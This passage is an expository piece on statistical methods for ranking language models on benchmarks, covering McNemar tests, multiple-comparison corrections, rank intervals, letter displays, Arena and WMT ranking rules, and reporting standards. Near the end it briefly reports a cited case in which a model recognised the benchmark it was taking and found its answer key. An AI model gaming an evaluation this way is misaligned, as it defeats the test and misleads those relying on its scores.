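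The choice of prior matters even more when testing for exact equality. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, separates tests for the absence of a meaningful effect, such as equivalence tests, from tests for the absence of any effect, such as the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. If the alternative to equality treats every split of the discordant items as equally likely, the Bayes factor favors equality between A and B by 3.5 to 1. But that alternative includes gaps of up to 12 points, which are implausible for two similar models. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points, the Bayes factor is about 1, so the data favor neither hypothesis.

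For A and B, a user of significance tests would report that the test found no difference, that the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 3.7 points, and that equivalence within 2 points is not shown. A Bayesian with a flat prior would report a 91% probability that A is better and a 67% probability that the gap is below 2 points, and would also leave the pair undecided. The Bayesian figures are more useful to someone who must choose a model now. If A and B cost the same, A is the better choice even though the two are tied.

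## Rank intervals, tiers and shared letters

In the three-model example, A is significantly better than C after Holm's correction, and B is tied with both. A table that ranks the models 1, 2 and 3 hides these ties. Several methods turn pairwise test results into a ranking that shows the ties.

### Shared letters

A compact letter display puts letters next to the models so that two models share a letter exactly when the test did not separate them. Here A gets "a", B gets "ab" and C gets "b". The input is the list of pairwise verdicts. Hans-Peter Piepho published the usual algorithm in 2004:

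1. Put all the models in one group, {A, B, C}.
2. For each pair that differs, replace every group containing both models with two copies, each missing one of them. Since A and C differ, {A, B, C} becomes {A, B} and {B, C}.
3. Delete any group that lies entirely inside another, and give each remaining group a letter.

Graves, Piepho and Selzer provide code for compact letter displays in R, and scikit-posthocs does the same in Python. Finding the display with the fewest letters is computationally hard. Gramm, Guo, Hüffner and colleagues (2007) show that it is equivalent to a known network problem. If we link every two tied models, each letter stands for a group of models that are all linked to one another, and the problem is to cover every link with as few groups as possible.

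The letter display only reproduces the test results, so any error guarantee comes from the tests. If they keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the chance that at least one pair of equally accurate models shares no letter is at most 5%.

Older textbooks list the results in order and underline each tied group. This fails when a model outside a tied group ranks between two of its members. D, the lightly modified version of A, scores 79.0%. In uncorrected asymptotic tests at the 5% level, A, D and C all differ from one another, and B is tied with all three. A line joining A and B would also include D, which ranks between them but differs from A. Models can share a letter without being adjacent, so A gets "a", D "b", B "abc" and C "c".

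emmeans' *Re-engineering CLDs*, part of the documentation for an R package, warns that people easily misread these displays. A shared letter looks like a finding that two models are the same, but it marks a pair for which the test found nothing. The display also hides how close each verdict was. B's tie with C (p = 0.068 before correction) looks just like its tie with A (p = 0.17).

With the same algorithm, a shared letter can instead mark a finding. In one variant, models share a letter only if they differ significantly, so A and C would both get "a" and B would get "b". In another, they share one only if they pass an equivalence test. With a margin of 2 points, no pair among A, B and C passes, so the letters would be "a", "b" and "c". In an ordinary display, those letters would mean that all three models differ significantly, so a table with letters needs a note that defines them.

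### Rank intervals

A rank interval is the range of ranks a model could truly hold, given the uncertainty in the results. It uses the same verdicts as the letters:

- The best possible rank is one plus the number of models that the tests found to be better.
- The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that the tests found to be worse.

The tests found no model better than A and one model worse, so A's interval is 1–2. B's is 1–3 and C's is 2–3.

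If every reported difference is real, every interval contains the true rank. A correction that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% across all pairs therefore gives at least a 95% chance that all the intervals are right together, which statisticians call simultaneous coverage.

Overlapping rank intervals don't imply a tie. The intervals for A and C both include rank 2, although A and C differ significantly. Readers comparing a particular pair still need the pairwise result.

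A weaker guarantee covers each model's rank separately rather than all ranks simultaneously. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build such intervals with Holm's procedure. For each model, they test whether each rival is better and whether each rival is worse, correcting each of these two sets of tests to a family-wise error rate of 2.5%. With ten models, the smallest two-sided p-value must be at most 0.0056 to be significant, compared with 0.0011 for simultaneous coverage, so the intervals are often narrower.

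Coverage for one model is enough for a developer who only wants to know where their own model stands, but not for a reader who picks out the winner after seeing the table. With ten equally accurate models, each could be placed anywhere from 1 to 10, but the top scorer's interval excludes some of those ranks about 15% of the time, the same error rate as for nine corrected tests against the top scorer. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) offers both kinds of coverage. It starts from confidence intervals for the differences between models and counts a rival as better or worse only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero.

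### Why resampling gives intervals that are too narrow

A common shortcut is to rank the models on thousands of bootstrap resamples of the items and report the range of the middle 95% of each model's ranks. For A, B and C, this gives the same intervals as before.

It works badly when models are tied. Neuhof and Benjamini simulated tasks with 10 or 30 models and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true ranks:

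| Method | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Holm's procedure | 99.9% | 98.4% |

The bootstrap fails because every resample is drawn from the observed scores. A model that scored high by chance in the original sample also scores high in most of the resamples, so it rarely drops to the bottom, even if it is no better than the rest.

The 66% figure depends partly on a strict definition of a correct interval. If several models are exactly equal, Neuhof and Benjamini give each of them all the ranks that the group occupies, and they count an interval as correct only if it contains all of those ranks. Real models are rarely exactly equal, but many leaderboards contain models that are very close, and for these a bootstrap interval can easily suggest an order that the data don't support.

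*TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds benchmarks for AI agents, compares nine models by resampling 107 benchmarks 5,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples. It led the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 6.6. The separate confidence intervals for the two models' scores overlap by more than 5 points, so a reader who compared only those would miss the difference.

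The other models are harder to rank. Four have rank intervals within 2 to 5, and the remaining four have ranks from 6 to 9. The gap between fifth and sixth place is 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.4. The corresponding p-value is about 0.008, which would not be significant after Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rank interval of 2–4 may also be too narrow, since the paper finds no significant difference between neighbors within its group.

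### Which models may be the best

Many readers care only about which model is best. In the three-model example, it could be A or B, because neither was significantly worse than any other model. C is ruled out because it was significantly worse than A.

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, proposed a procedure for this question. It starts with all the models:

1. Test whether all the models still in the set perform equally well.
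2. If the test rejects this, remove the worst model and go back to step 1.
3. If it doesn't, stop and report the models that are left.

The original procedure is meant for economists who compare forecasts, and it calculates p-values with a bootstrap. For right-or-wrong scores, we can use Cochran's Q instead. For A, B and C, it gives p = 0.007, so we remove C. McNemar's test then gives p = 0.17 for A and B, so the procedure stops and the final set is {A, B}.

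With enough data, the set has at least a 95% probability of containing every model that is truly best or tied for best. This needs no further correction for the number of rounds, because on a large sample the procedure removes the weaker models first, so a truly best model is at risk of removal only once all the remaining models are equal. A test at the 5% level then rejects equality only 5% of the time. This argument is less reliable on a small sample, because a weaker model can outscore the best one by luck.

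A large set usually means there is little evidence to tell the models apart. If the same proportions had come from 300 items, Q would have been 2.99 (p = 0.22), and all three models would have stayed in the set. A weak model can therefore count as "among the best" just because the benchmark is small.

Either A or B may be the best of the three models, and C is not. Calling A and B "joint first" would be wrong because it suggests that they are equally good and that both are better than C, and the tests have shown neither. "Joint first" would be right if every model in the group were significantly better than every model outside it, and the models in the group also passed an equivalence test with a stated margin.

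### What tiers leave out

Some rankings divide the models into tiers. Khosravi and Huo define the tiers from the results of the pairwise tests. Tier 1 contains every model that no other model has beaten. Every other model is one tier below the lowest-placed model that has beaten it. A and B are therefore in tier 1, and C is in tier 2.

It may seem to follow that B is better than C, but the tests did not separate them. B is in tier 1 only because the rule starts from the top. If we start from the bottom instead, and put every model that has beaten no other in the lowest tier, B joins C:

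| Model | Letters | Rank interval | May be best | Tier, from the top | Tier, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | 1–2 | Yes | Upper | Upper |
| B | ab | 1–3 | Yes | Upper | Lower |
| C | b | 2–3 | No | Lower | Lower |

Both divisions follow from the same verdicts, and there is no statistical reason to prefer either.

Khosravi and Huo prove that if all the reported differences are real, a model in tier 3 has a true rank of 3 or worse, and likewise for every other tier. This adds no information for tier 1, since every model has a rank of 1 or worse. Models in the same tier may differ in accuracy, because sharing a tier means only that the tests did not separate them. Rank intervals are better for a published table because they show that B's position is uncertain.

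### Ranks on new subjects and new tasks

A rank interval also depends on what counts as one observation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports very different intervals from the same results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. Each model answered 100 questions per subject, with 100 different wordings of the prompt.

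| One observation is | Number | Resulting rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | A single rank for every model |
| The average for one prompt wording | 100 | Much the same |
| The average for one subject | 57 | Overlapping; three models could be fourth |

The three analyses give the same average scores but different standard errors. Counting every answer separately is pseudoreplication and greatly overstates the evidence about new questions. With subjects as the observations, the intervals apply to other subjects of the same kind. Using only 57 of the prompt wordings made little difference, so the wider intervals come from real variation between subjects, not from having fewer observations.

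Even when every model has a single rank, the gaps may be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also count a rival as better or worse only if the difference exceeds a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 points, the intervals overlapped in all three analyses. In our example, a margin of 1 point removes the only difference, so all three rank intervals become 1–3. The one-sided p-value for A leading C by more than 1 point is 0.014, above the 0.0083 that Holm's procedure requires for the six directional tests among three models.

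The ranking can also depend on the subject. In virology, the 15 models were almost indistinguishable, while in clinical knowledge they formed several distinct groups. Neuhof and Benjamini give a method for dropping subjects that don't separate the models, and it removed 27 of the 57. They set aside part of the 5% error allowance for this selection because the selection uses the results. The remaining subjects give a clearer ranking, but it is no longer a ranking by MMLU accuracy.

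Someone choosing a model for a new task needs a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the model's rank on an untested task. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini calculate it from the model's rank intervals on the tested tasks, one per task. They sort the best possible ranks from these intervals and take a value near the good end as one limit. They then sort the worst possible ranks and take a value near the bad end as the other. The guarantee holds only if the new task comes from the same population as the tested ones.

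In an example with 47 MMLU subjects, a model's prediction interval runs from the 12th-best of its best possible ranks to the 12th-worst of its worst possible ranks. This guarantees only 45% coverage, so the model's rank on a new subject may well fall outside the interval. In simulations with the same quantile setting, actual coverage was about 70% to 99%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with 47 subjects would require using the most extreme ranks at both ends, which would make the interval very wide for most models.

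More questions per subject make a confidence interval narrower, but they may narrow a prediction interval only slightly. If a model is truly second in law and ninth in physics, its rank on the next subject stays hard to predict however precisely we measure the first two. On TabArena, a benchmark with 51 data sets, two leading models, CAT and RealMLP, had identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CAT had wide rank intervals on most of the data sets, while RealMLP had narrow intervals on some and wide ones on others.

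### Friedman, Nemenyi and critical difference diagrams

Machine learning papers often compare models across many data sets with the Friedman test, followed by the Nemenyi test. Demšar recommended this approach in 2006 in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. The input is one score per model and data set. On each data set, the analyst ranks the models from best to worst, and then averages each model's ranks. With K models, T data sets and average ranks Rⱼ, the Friedman statistic is

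12T / (K(K + 1)) × (sum of Rⱼ² − K(K + 1)²/4).

If the models perform equally well, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the test is significant, the Nemenyi test compares the pairs. Two models differ if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

q × √(K(K + 1) / (6T)),

where q is 2.34 for three models and 3.16 for ten, at the 5% level. This limits the family-wise error rate for all pairs when all the models are equal.

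Suppose we also run A, B and C on ten other benchmarks, and their average ranks are 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6. The Friedman statistic is 7.2 (p = 0.027). The critical difference is 1.05, so A differs from C, and B is again tied with both. A critical difference diagram marks the average ranks on a line and draws a bar over each group of tied models. The bars never have to skip a model, because the critical difference is the same for every pair.

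The Friedman and Nemenyi tests, which are of no use with a single benchmark, show whether A tends to rank above C on data sets like those in the collection, whereas McNemar's test shows whether A is more accurate than C on items like those in one benchmark. The number of items in each data set doesn't enter the Friedman and Nemenyi formulas, and a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20. With ten models and six benchmarks, two average ranks have to be more than 5.5 places apart to differ significantly, even if every benchmark has 10,000 items.

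However, the Friedman statistic becomes Cochran's Q if we treat every item as its own data set and correct for tied ranks.

A serious flaw of the Nemenyi test is that the result for two models depends on the others in the table. Suppose A beats B on six of ten data sets. With only these two models, A has the better average rank. Now add eight models that all finish between A and B whenever B wins, and never when A wins. B then leads A by nine places on four data sets and trails by one place on six, so B's average rank is 3 places better, even though neither model's scores have changed. A paired test on the two models' scores across data sets avoids this problem.

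### Leaderboards that people check repeatedly

The guarantees so far fail when people keep checking the standings while an evaluation is running, as the simulation by Khosravi and Huo with six equal models showed. They also tried other accuracies and other tests, again with 200 looks, and counted a run as wrong if any look produced a false difference. The first two methods in the table use Holm's correction, and the last is their own:

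| True accuracies | Exact McNemar test | Paired z test | Rank confidence sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equal | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Two pairs of equals | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No exact ties, some gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

Khosravi and Huo's method measures evidence with imaginary bets. To test whether A is better than C, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets a fixed share of it on A at every item. With a share of 25%, the capital grows by a quarter when only A is right, shrinks by a quarter when only C is right, and stays the same when they agree. If A is no better than C, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often anyone checks. Because the best share depends on the unknown true gap, the method averages over five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50%.

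Between A and C, 83 discordant items favor A and 48 favor C, and the average capital after 1,000 items is about 30. This would be enough if A and C were the only models. To rank several models, the method checks every possible ordering, including those with ties. For each ordering, it averages the capital on all the bets that should fail if that ordering is true, and discards the ordering if the average reaches 20. It reports only what all the remaining orderings share.

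If C is best, A second and B last, the bets on A over C (30), B over C (2.5) and B over A (0.2) should fail. Their values average about 11. Unless the average reached 20 at an earlier look, this ordering isn't ruled out, so the method can't rank A above C. All three models keep a rank interval of 1–3.

Being able to check the results at any time reduces statistical power. If the results continued in the same proportions, the betting method would need about 1,300 items to separate A from C, compared with about 610 for a single planned McNemar test with Holm's correction.

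Khosravi and Huo found a smaller loss of power in their own comparisons. In a simulation with two tied pairs among six models, their betting method detected 12.8 of the 13 true differences after 2,000 items, compared with 13.0 for a single planned look with Holm's correction. They also used real results for the twenty highest-scoring models on six benchmarks. After a quarter of the items, single-look methods detected up to 8 percentage points more of the true differences than the betting method. After half the items, the betting method matched or beat the best single-look method on five benchmarks and was 4 points behind on the sixth, TruthfulQA. Any method can easily detect large gaps, so the loss of power is mainly for close pairs.

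By the end of MMLU, with all 395 models in the data, the betting method had found 99.6% of the true differences and formed 225 tiers, compared with 88% and 26 tiers for Holm's correction. But the "true" ranking in this analysis is the ranking on MMLU's own 14,042 items. Once a model has answered nearly all of them, its final score is almost certain, and the betting method uses this. The Holm analysis treats the items as a sample from a larger population. The 225 tiers therefore describe benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy.

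The method can also save computing time, because an evaluator can stop testing a model as soon as its position is clear enough. Deciding whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation. On WinoGrande, a smaller benchmark, it took 47% and left a few models near the boundary unclassified.

The guarantee requires a random order of items that doesn't depend on the results, and a list of models fixed in advance. The second condition rules out many public leaderboards, which add new models every month. An evaluator who runs all the items and analyzes them once doesn't need the method, and gets more power from Holm's correction.

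## How benchmark papers report ties, and what they should report

Some recent benchmark papers that use McNemar's test publish only p-values, while others also give b and c or release every model's result on every item. Readers need this extra detail to judge a claimed difference or tie.

### A tie at the top of DRBENCHER

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) tests six models on 268 questions. Each question requires a model to identify something from clues, look up its properties and do a calculation. Each model answered every question three times, and a majority vote decided whether the result counted as right. An appendix gives McNemar p-values for all 15 pairs of models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick "form a statistical tie" at the top.

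The paper mentions no correction for the 15 tests, but a correction would not have changed this tie, because it can only raise p-values. Opus's leads over the other three models would also have stayed significant, because the p-values for those comparisons are below 0.001 and Bonferroni's correction sets the threshold at 0.0033.

A bigger problem is that the p-values appear next to accuracies that the test did not compare. The text gives averages over three runs, 20.1% for Opus and 18.4% for Gemini, a gap of 1.7 points. The test compared majority-vote results, in which Opus was right on 54 questions and Gemini on 46, a gap of 3.0 points.

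The appendix doesn't give b and c, but it is possible to work them out. The published p-values fit the continuity-corrected test. For Opus and Gemini, b − c is 8, and (8 − 1)²/(b + c) gives p = 0.243 if b + c is 36. So b is 22 and c is 14. The same calculation works for the other two pairs:

| Pair | Right after the vote | b and c, reconstructed | Difference in points (95% interval) | Published p |
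|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Gemini | 54 and 46 | 22 and 14 | 3.0 (−1.4 to 7.4) | 0.243 |
| Opus and Llama | 54 and 44 | 25 and 15 | 3.7 (−0.9 to 8.3) | 0.155 |
| Gemini and Llama | 46 and 44 | 19 and 17 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 5.1) | 0.868 |

Opus may therefore be as much as 7 points better than Gemini, which got only 17% of the questions right. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because up to three questions can be about the same mountain, company or chemical compound.

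### Three papers that report more

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Human annotators compared two placements at a time, and language models had to predict their choices. The researchers trained a small model on some of these choices and compared it with eight large models, once with the advertisements labeled as sponsored and once without labels. They applied Holm's correction to the eight McNemar tests in each condition, and the small model was significantly better in all 16 tests. This family of tests suits the paper's main claim, which is about the trained model, not the order of the other eight.

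Holm's correction doesn't account for related items, though. The 3,714 test rows in the labeled condition come from only about 50 conversations. Each conversation provides six pairs of placements with six questions about each pair, and judging by the number of rows, every pair probably appears in both orders. The closest rival with labeled advertisements was Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.4 points behind, with a McNemar statistic of 6.9 (p = 0.0088). If the second order added no information, the statistic would halve and the p-value would rise to about 0.06. An intraclass correlation of 0.012 within conversations would also make the result non-significant. Without labels, the smallest of the eight statistics is 26.4, so that conclusion is much safer.

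The fullest reporting is in a medical paper, *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026). It tests five models that choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each. It compares them with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, on 172 exam questions in Spanish and English and on 52 diagnostic cases. The paper uses the exact test and applies Holm's correction within three stated families: ten comparisons with GPT-6 Sol on the exam questions, five between the two languages, and five with GPT-6 Sol on the cases. For every comparison with GPT-6 Sol, a table gives both discordant counts, the difference with its interval and the adjusted p-value.

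The counts show that some results are fragile. On the diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Luna scored 13.5 points below GPT-6 Sol, with an adjusted p-value of 0.045, but the discordant cases split only 8 to 1. GPT-6 Sol also changed its answer on 6 of the 52 cases over three runs. Its accuracy stayed the same and GPT-6 Luna's answers never changed, so the gap was seven cases in every run. But a 9-to-2 split, which has the same gap, would have given a p-value of 0.065 even without correction. Madrid-García and colleagues warn that this difference rests on few discordant cases.

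The researchers are also careful not to rank models they didn't compare. GPT-6 Luna, Clef and Jev scored 63.5%, 59.6% and 50.0% on the cases, but the paper notes that their order is not established because nobody tested them against one another. However, the researchers didn't register an analysis plan, so readers have to trust that they chose the three families before seeing the results.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* mentions no correction for multiple tests but publishes more of the underlying data. It tests whether models prefer the correct sentence in 1,444 pairs, and gives b and c for its main claims. For one model, further training on Ukrainian fixed errors on 164 pairs and introduced errors on 37. The gain is 8.8 percentage points, and although the paper doesn't report an interval for it, the counts are enough to calculate a 95% interval from 6.9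 to 10.7.

That interval treats the pairs as independent, although the 300 pairs about forms of address share only eight sentence frames. Anyone can use the released per-pair scores to group the related pairs, choose a family of tests and correct for multiple comparisons.

| Paper | McNemar tests | Correction | b and c | Interval for the difference | Item-level results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
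| Lee and colleagues | All 15 pairs of six models | None mentioned | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Ai and colleagues | Eight in each condition, all with one trained model | Holm | No | No | Human judgments released |
| Madrid-García and colleagues | Families of ten, five and five | Holm | For the 15 comparisons with GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Public for exam questions, on request for cases |
| *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* | Selected pairs of models and of scoring methods | None mentioned | For the main claims | No | Public for all 19 models |

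### Bold type for the highest score

Many tables print only the highest score in bold, which in the three-model example would be A's 80.0%. Many readers would conclude that A is the best model, even though A would score higher on about 18% of samples of 1,000 items if B were truly 1 point better.

Bold type is even less informative for small subsets of a benchmark. Lee and colleagues highlight the best score in each subject, including Opus's 35.1% in biochemistry, where Gemini scored 28.8%. With only 37 questions, that gap is a little over two questions. If each question is marked right or wrong once, the difference can't be significant on the exact test unless the gap is at least six questions, or 16 percentage points.

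A better convention is to highlight every model that may be the best, which here means both A and B. *Signs of Struggle* (Kuber, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that detects distorted thinking in teenagers' forum posts, does something similar. Its main results table puts the best result in bold and underlines results that are not significantly different from it. Another table uses only bold, highlighting 0.77 ± 0.08 but not 0.74 ± 0.01, so a reader might think the first result is clearly better.

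### Ties read from overlapping intervals

Another common mistake is to call two models tied because their separate confidence intervals overlap. The simple 95% intervals are 77.5% to 82.5% for A and 73.9% to 79.1% for C. They overlap by 1.6 points, yet the difference between A and C is significant on the paired test, even after Holm's correction.

| Way of comparing A and C | Gap needed to call them different |
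|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals must not overlap | 5.1 points |
| Unpaired test at the 5% level | 3.6 points |
| McNemar's test at the 5% level | 2.2 points |

The overlap rule is so strict because it ignores the pairing and adds the two margins of error in full, as if both scores were likely to be off by that much in opposite directions. If two such intervals don't overlap, a single paired z test at the 5% level will always find a difference, but if they do overlap, the models may or may not differ.

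Published results also include pairs of models whose intervals overlap even though their paired difference is significant. In *LLMAdBench*, the trained model's interval with labeled advertisements is 48.9% to 52.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 46.5% to 49.7%. These intervals overlap, but the published McNemar test gives p = 0.0088. On the diagnostic cases of Madrid-García and colleagues, the intervals for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna overlap by 11 points, but the paired difference is significant.

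Error bars can also suggest a difference where tests find none. If a chart shows one standard error on either side of each score, the bars for A and C don't overlap, but neither would the bars for many pairs where no test finds a significant difference. Readers need to know what the bars represent before drawing conclusions from them.

### "No significant difference" turned into "equal"

Papers also claim that two results are the same because the p-value is above 0.05. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* measures each model by two methods, comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences and asking it which one is correct. McNemar's test between the two methods gives p-values of 1.00, 0.90, 0.07 and 0.002 for four models. The paper concludes that the first three models "show agreement between the channels".

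The p-value of 0.07 is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 65.1% by probability and 67.0% when asked. From these figures, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 4 points. The fourth model, which the paper counts as a disagreement, has a gap of 3.5 points. That is within Qwen's interval, so the data don't show that the two methods agree any better for Qwen than for the fourth model.

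The same paper says that one model's 10-point drop on 60 pairs about verb government, the case a verb requires, is within the range of chance. The drop is a net loss of six pairs. If the model lost six and gained none, the exact test gives p = 0.03, but if it lost seven and gained one, p = 0.07. The text doesn't give b and c, so a reader has to check the claim against the released scores.

Madrid-García and colleagues word such results better. They report no detectable difference between Spanish and English for any of the five models and add that the intervals don't rule out differences of several points. For Jev, the interval runs from 5.2 points worse in English to 2.3 points better.

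### The ranking rules of Arena and WMT

Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The votes give each model a score with a confidence interval. Under the rule its organizers published in 2024, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If every interval contains its model's true score, no model gets a rank worse than its true one.

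The drawback of this guarantee is that many models share a good rank. The rule puts A, B and C all in first place when applied to their separate intervals. Applied to the paired test results, it would put A and B first and C second. Either way, the rank is only the best one a model could hold, and a reader who sees B in first place doesn't learn that it may be third.

The rule can also favor models with few votes, because they have wide intervals. Suppose the leader has a score of 1,400 ± 5, model Y has 1,388 ± 5 and model X has 1,385 ± 20. X's interval reaches above the leader's lower limit of 1,395, so X ranks first. Y's interval ends at 1,393, so Y ranks second even though its score is higher than X's.

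WMT, an annual machine translation conference, ranks translation systems by human ratings. In 2022, the organizers tested pairs of systems for significant differences. From the results, they gave each system a range of ranks, calculated in the same way as the rank intervals described earlier. They also used the results to divide the systems into clusters, with a boundary only where every system above it was significantly better than every system below it.

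Because B is tied with both A and C, no cluster boundary can separate them, and all three models end up in one cluster. Anyone who reads a cluster as a group of tied systems will wrongly think that A and C are tied. Boundaries between clusters are reliable, since the tests support every difference across them. For systems in the same cluster, the rank ranges are more informative.

### What conferences ask for

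Conference checklists require much less information than a reader needs to check a tie. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors in its 2025 checklist whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance for their main experiments. It tells them to explain what kind of variation the error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may answer no if they give a reason.

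Authors fill in the Responsible NLP checklist for the ACL's language processing conferences. It includes questions about descriptive statistics, such as error bars, and about whether the paper makes clear if a result is a maximum, an average or a single run.

Neither checklist specifically asks for a paired test, a correction for multiple comparisons or item-level results. A paper can satisfy both checklists by reporting a separate interval for each model, which is the kind of reporting that makes A and C look tied.

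### A reporting standard

A paper that ranks models on the same items should report the following:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Item-level results for every model, with a label showing which items belong together | Readers can test pairs that the paper left out, use another version of the test or adjust for clusters |
| b and c for each claimed difference | Total scores don't determine them, and they show how few items a result may rest on |
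| The difference in points, with its confidence interval | The p-value doesn't show how large the difference is |
| The version of the test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, the family of tests and the correction | Near the threshold, each of these choices can change the verdict |
| The number of runs per item, how the paper combines them, and any clusters | Counting reruns or related questions as independent items exaggerates the evidence |
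| Rank intervals or shared letters | Ranks of 1, 2 and 3 hide ties |
| An equivalence margin chosen in advance, if the paper claims that models are equal | A non-significant result can't support that claim |

If a results table has room for only one addition, b and c are the best choice. With these counts and the number of items, a reader can calculate the difference, its interval and every version of the p-value, as long as there is one result per item and the items are independent. A reader can't calculate the difference, its interval or the other versions of the p-value from one p-value alone.

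For the three-model example, the main table could look like this:

| Model | Items right | Accuracy | Letters | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80.0% | a | 1–2 |
| B | 785 | 78.5% | ab | 1–3 |
| C | 765 | 76.5% | b | 2–3 |

A second table gives the comparisons:

| Pair | b | c | Difference in points (95% interval) | p | p after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 68 | 53 | 1.5 (−0.7 to 3.7) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
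| B and C | 70 | 50 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.1) | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| A and C | 83 | 48 | 3.5 (1.3 to 5.7) | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The note below the tables would read: "We ran each model once on 1,000 independent items. We compared all three pairs with two-sided asymptotic McNemar tests and applied Holm's correction. Models share a letter if they did not differ significantly at the 5% level after correction, which does not show that they are equal. Each interval is for a single pair and is not corrected for multiple comparisons."

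In the text, the paper could then report the significant difference as "A was more accurate than C by 3.5 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.7; 83 items against 48; adjusted p = 0.007)."

A paper could report the tie between A and B as follows: "The test found no significant difference between A and B (difference 1.5 points, 95% interval −0.7 to 3.7; 68 items only A answered correctly, 53 only B; adjusted p = 0.17), so B may be slightly better, or A may lead by more than 3 points."

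The second sentence is longer than "A and B perform equally", but it includes the information someone needs to choose between the two models. The table has no equivalence margin because the text contains no claim that any two models are equal.

### What total scores alone can settle

When a paper publishes only total scores, a reader can still find limits for the p-value, provided that each model has one right-or-wrong result per item and the items are independent. The number of discordant items is at least the gap between the two scores, counted in items. It is at most the two models' combined errors or their combined correct answers, whichever is smaller.

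If two models' scores differ by five items or fewer, the difference can't be significant on the exact test, however large the benchmark is. A split of 5 to 0 isn't significant, and more discordant items with the same gap would raise the p-value.

At the other extreme, a difference is always significant on a single asymptotic test if the square of the gap, counted in items, is more than 3.84 times the largest possible number of discordant items. This is most useful when scores are high. Suppose two models score 99% and 97% on 1,000 items. They make 10 and 30 errors, so the gap is 20 items and at most 40 items are discordant. The statistic is at least 20²/40 = 10, and the p-value is at most 0.002.

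A and C fall between these extremes. Their 435 errors mean the p-value can't be above 0.093, but their gap is 35 items, and it would have to be at least 41 to guarantee significance.

In such cases, the reader can estimate the number of discordant items with Wang's rule of thumb, as N × p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy of the two models:

| Pair | Estimated discordant items | Actual | Estimated p | Actual p |
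|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 164 | 121 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| B and C | 174 | 120 | 0.13 | 0.068 |
| A and C | 170 | 131 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The estimate leads to the right conclusion for all three pairs here, but it can be far too high for closely related models and too low for models that mostly guess.

### Large tables and leaked questions

One objection to this standard is that nobody can read a full set of comparisons. For twenty models, a table with a row for each pair would take up several pages. The main text doesn't need such a table, since rank intervals summarize the verdicts with one entry per model and the text can give b and c for the few differences it discusses. All the other counts fit in a square grid, in which each cell shows how many items the model in that row got right and the model in that column got wrong:

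| | A wrong | B wrong | C wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | – | 68 | 83 |
| B right | 53 | – | 70 |
| C right | 48 | 50 | – |

A grid for twenty models has 380 numbers and belongs in an appendix or a data file. If the paper releases item-level results, the grid is optional because anyone can calculate it from them.

The more serious objection is that releasing results may contaminate the benchmark by letting its questions or answers into the training data of future models. Lee and colleagues note that answers to fixed benchmarks leak onto the web, and cite a case in which a model identified the benchmark it was taking and found the answer key.

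The risk depends on what a paper releases. A file of ones and zeros with arbitrary item numbers contains no questions or answers, and McNemar's test needs nothing else. Full responses are much riskier. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model's chosen options, if marked right or wrong, reveal the answer to every item the model got right.

Item-level results, even as ones and zeros, can reveal a benchmark's secret answer key if anyone can submit. With four options per question, someone could submit "first option" for every item, then "second option", then "third option", and the three sets of results would reveal the whole key. Such a benchmark can instead publish the grid of b and c for established models, which reveals very little about any single item, and give the item-level file only to researchers who ask for it.

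Madrid-García and colleagues have a similar release policy. They published all the responses to the exam questions, which were already public, but provide the diagnostic cases and the responses to them only on request. When a benchmark's questions are already public, releasing item-level scores adds almost no further risk, so there is little reason to withhold them.
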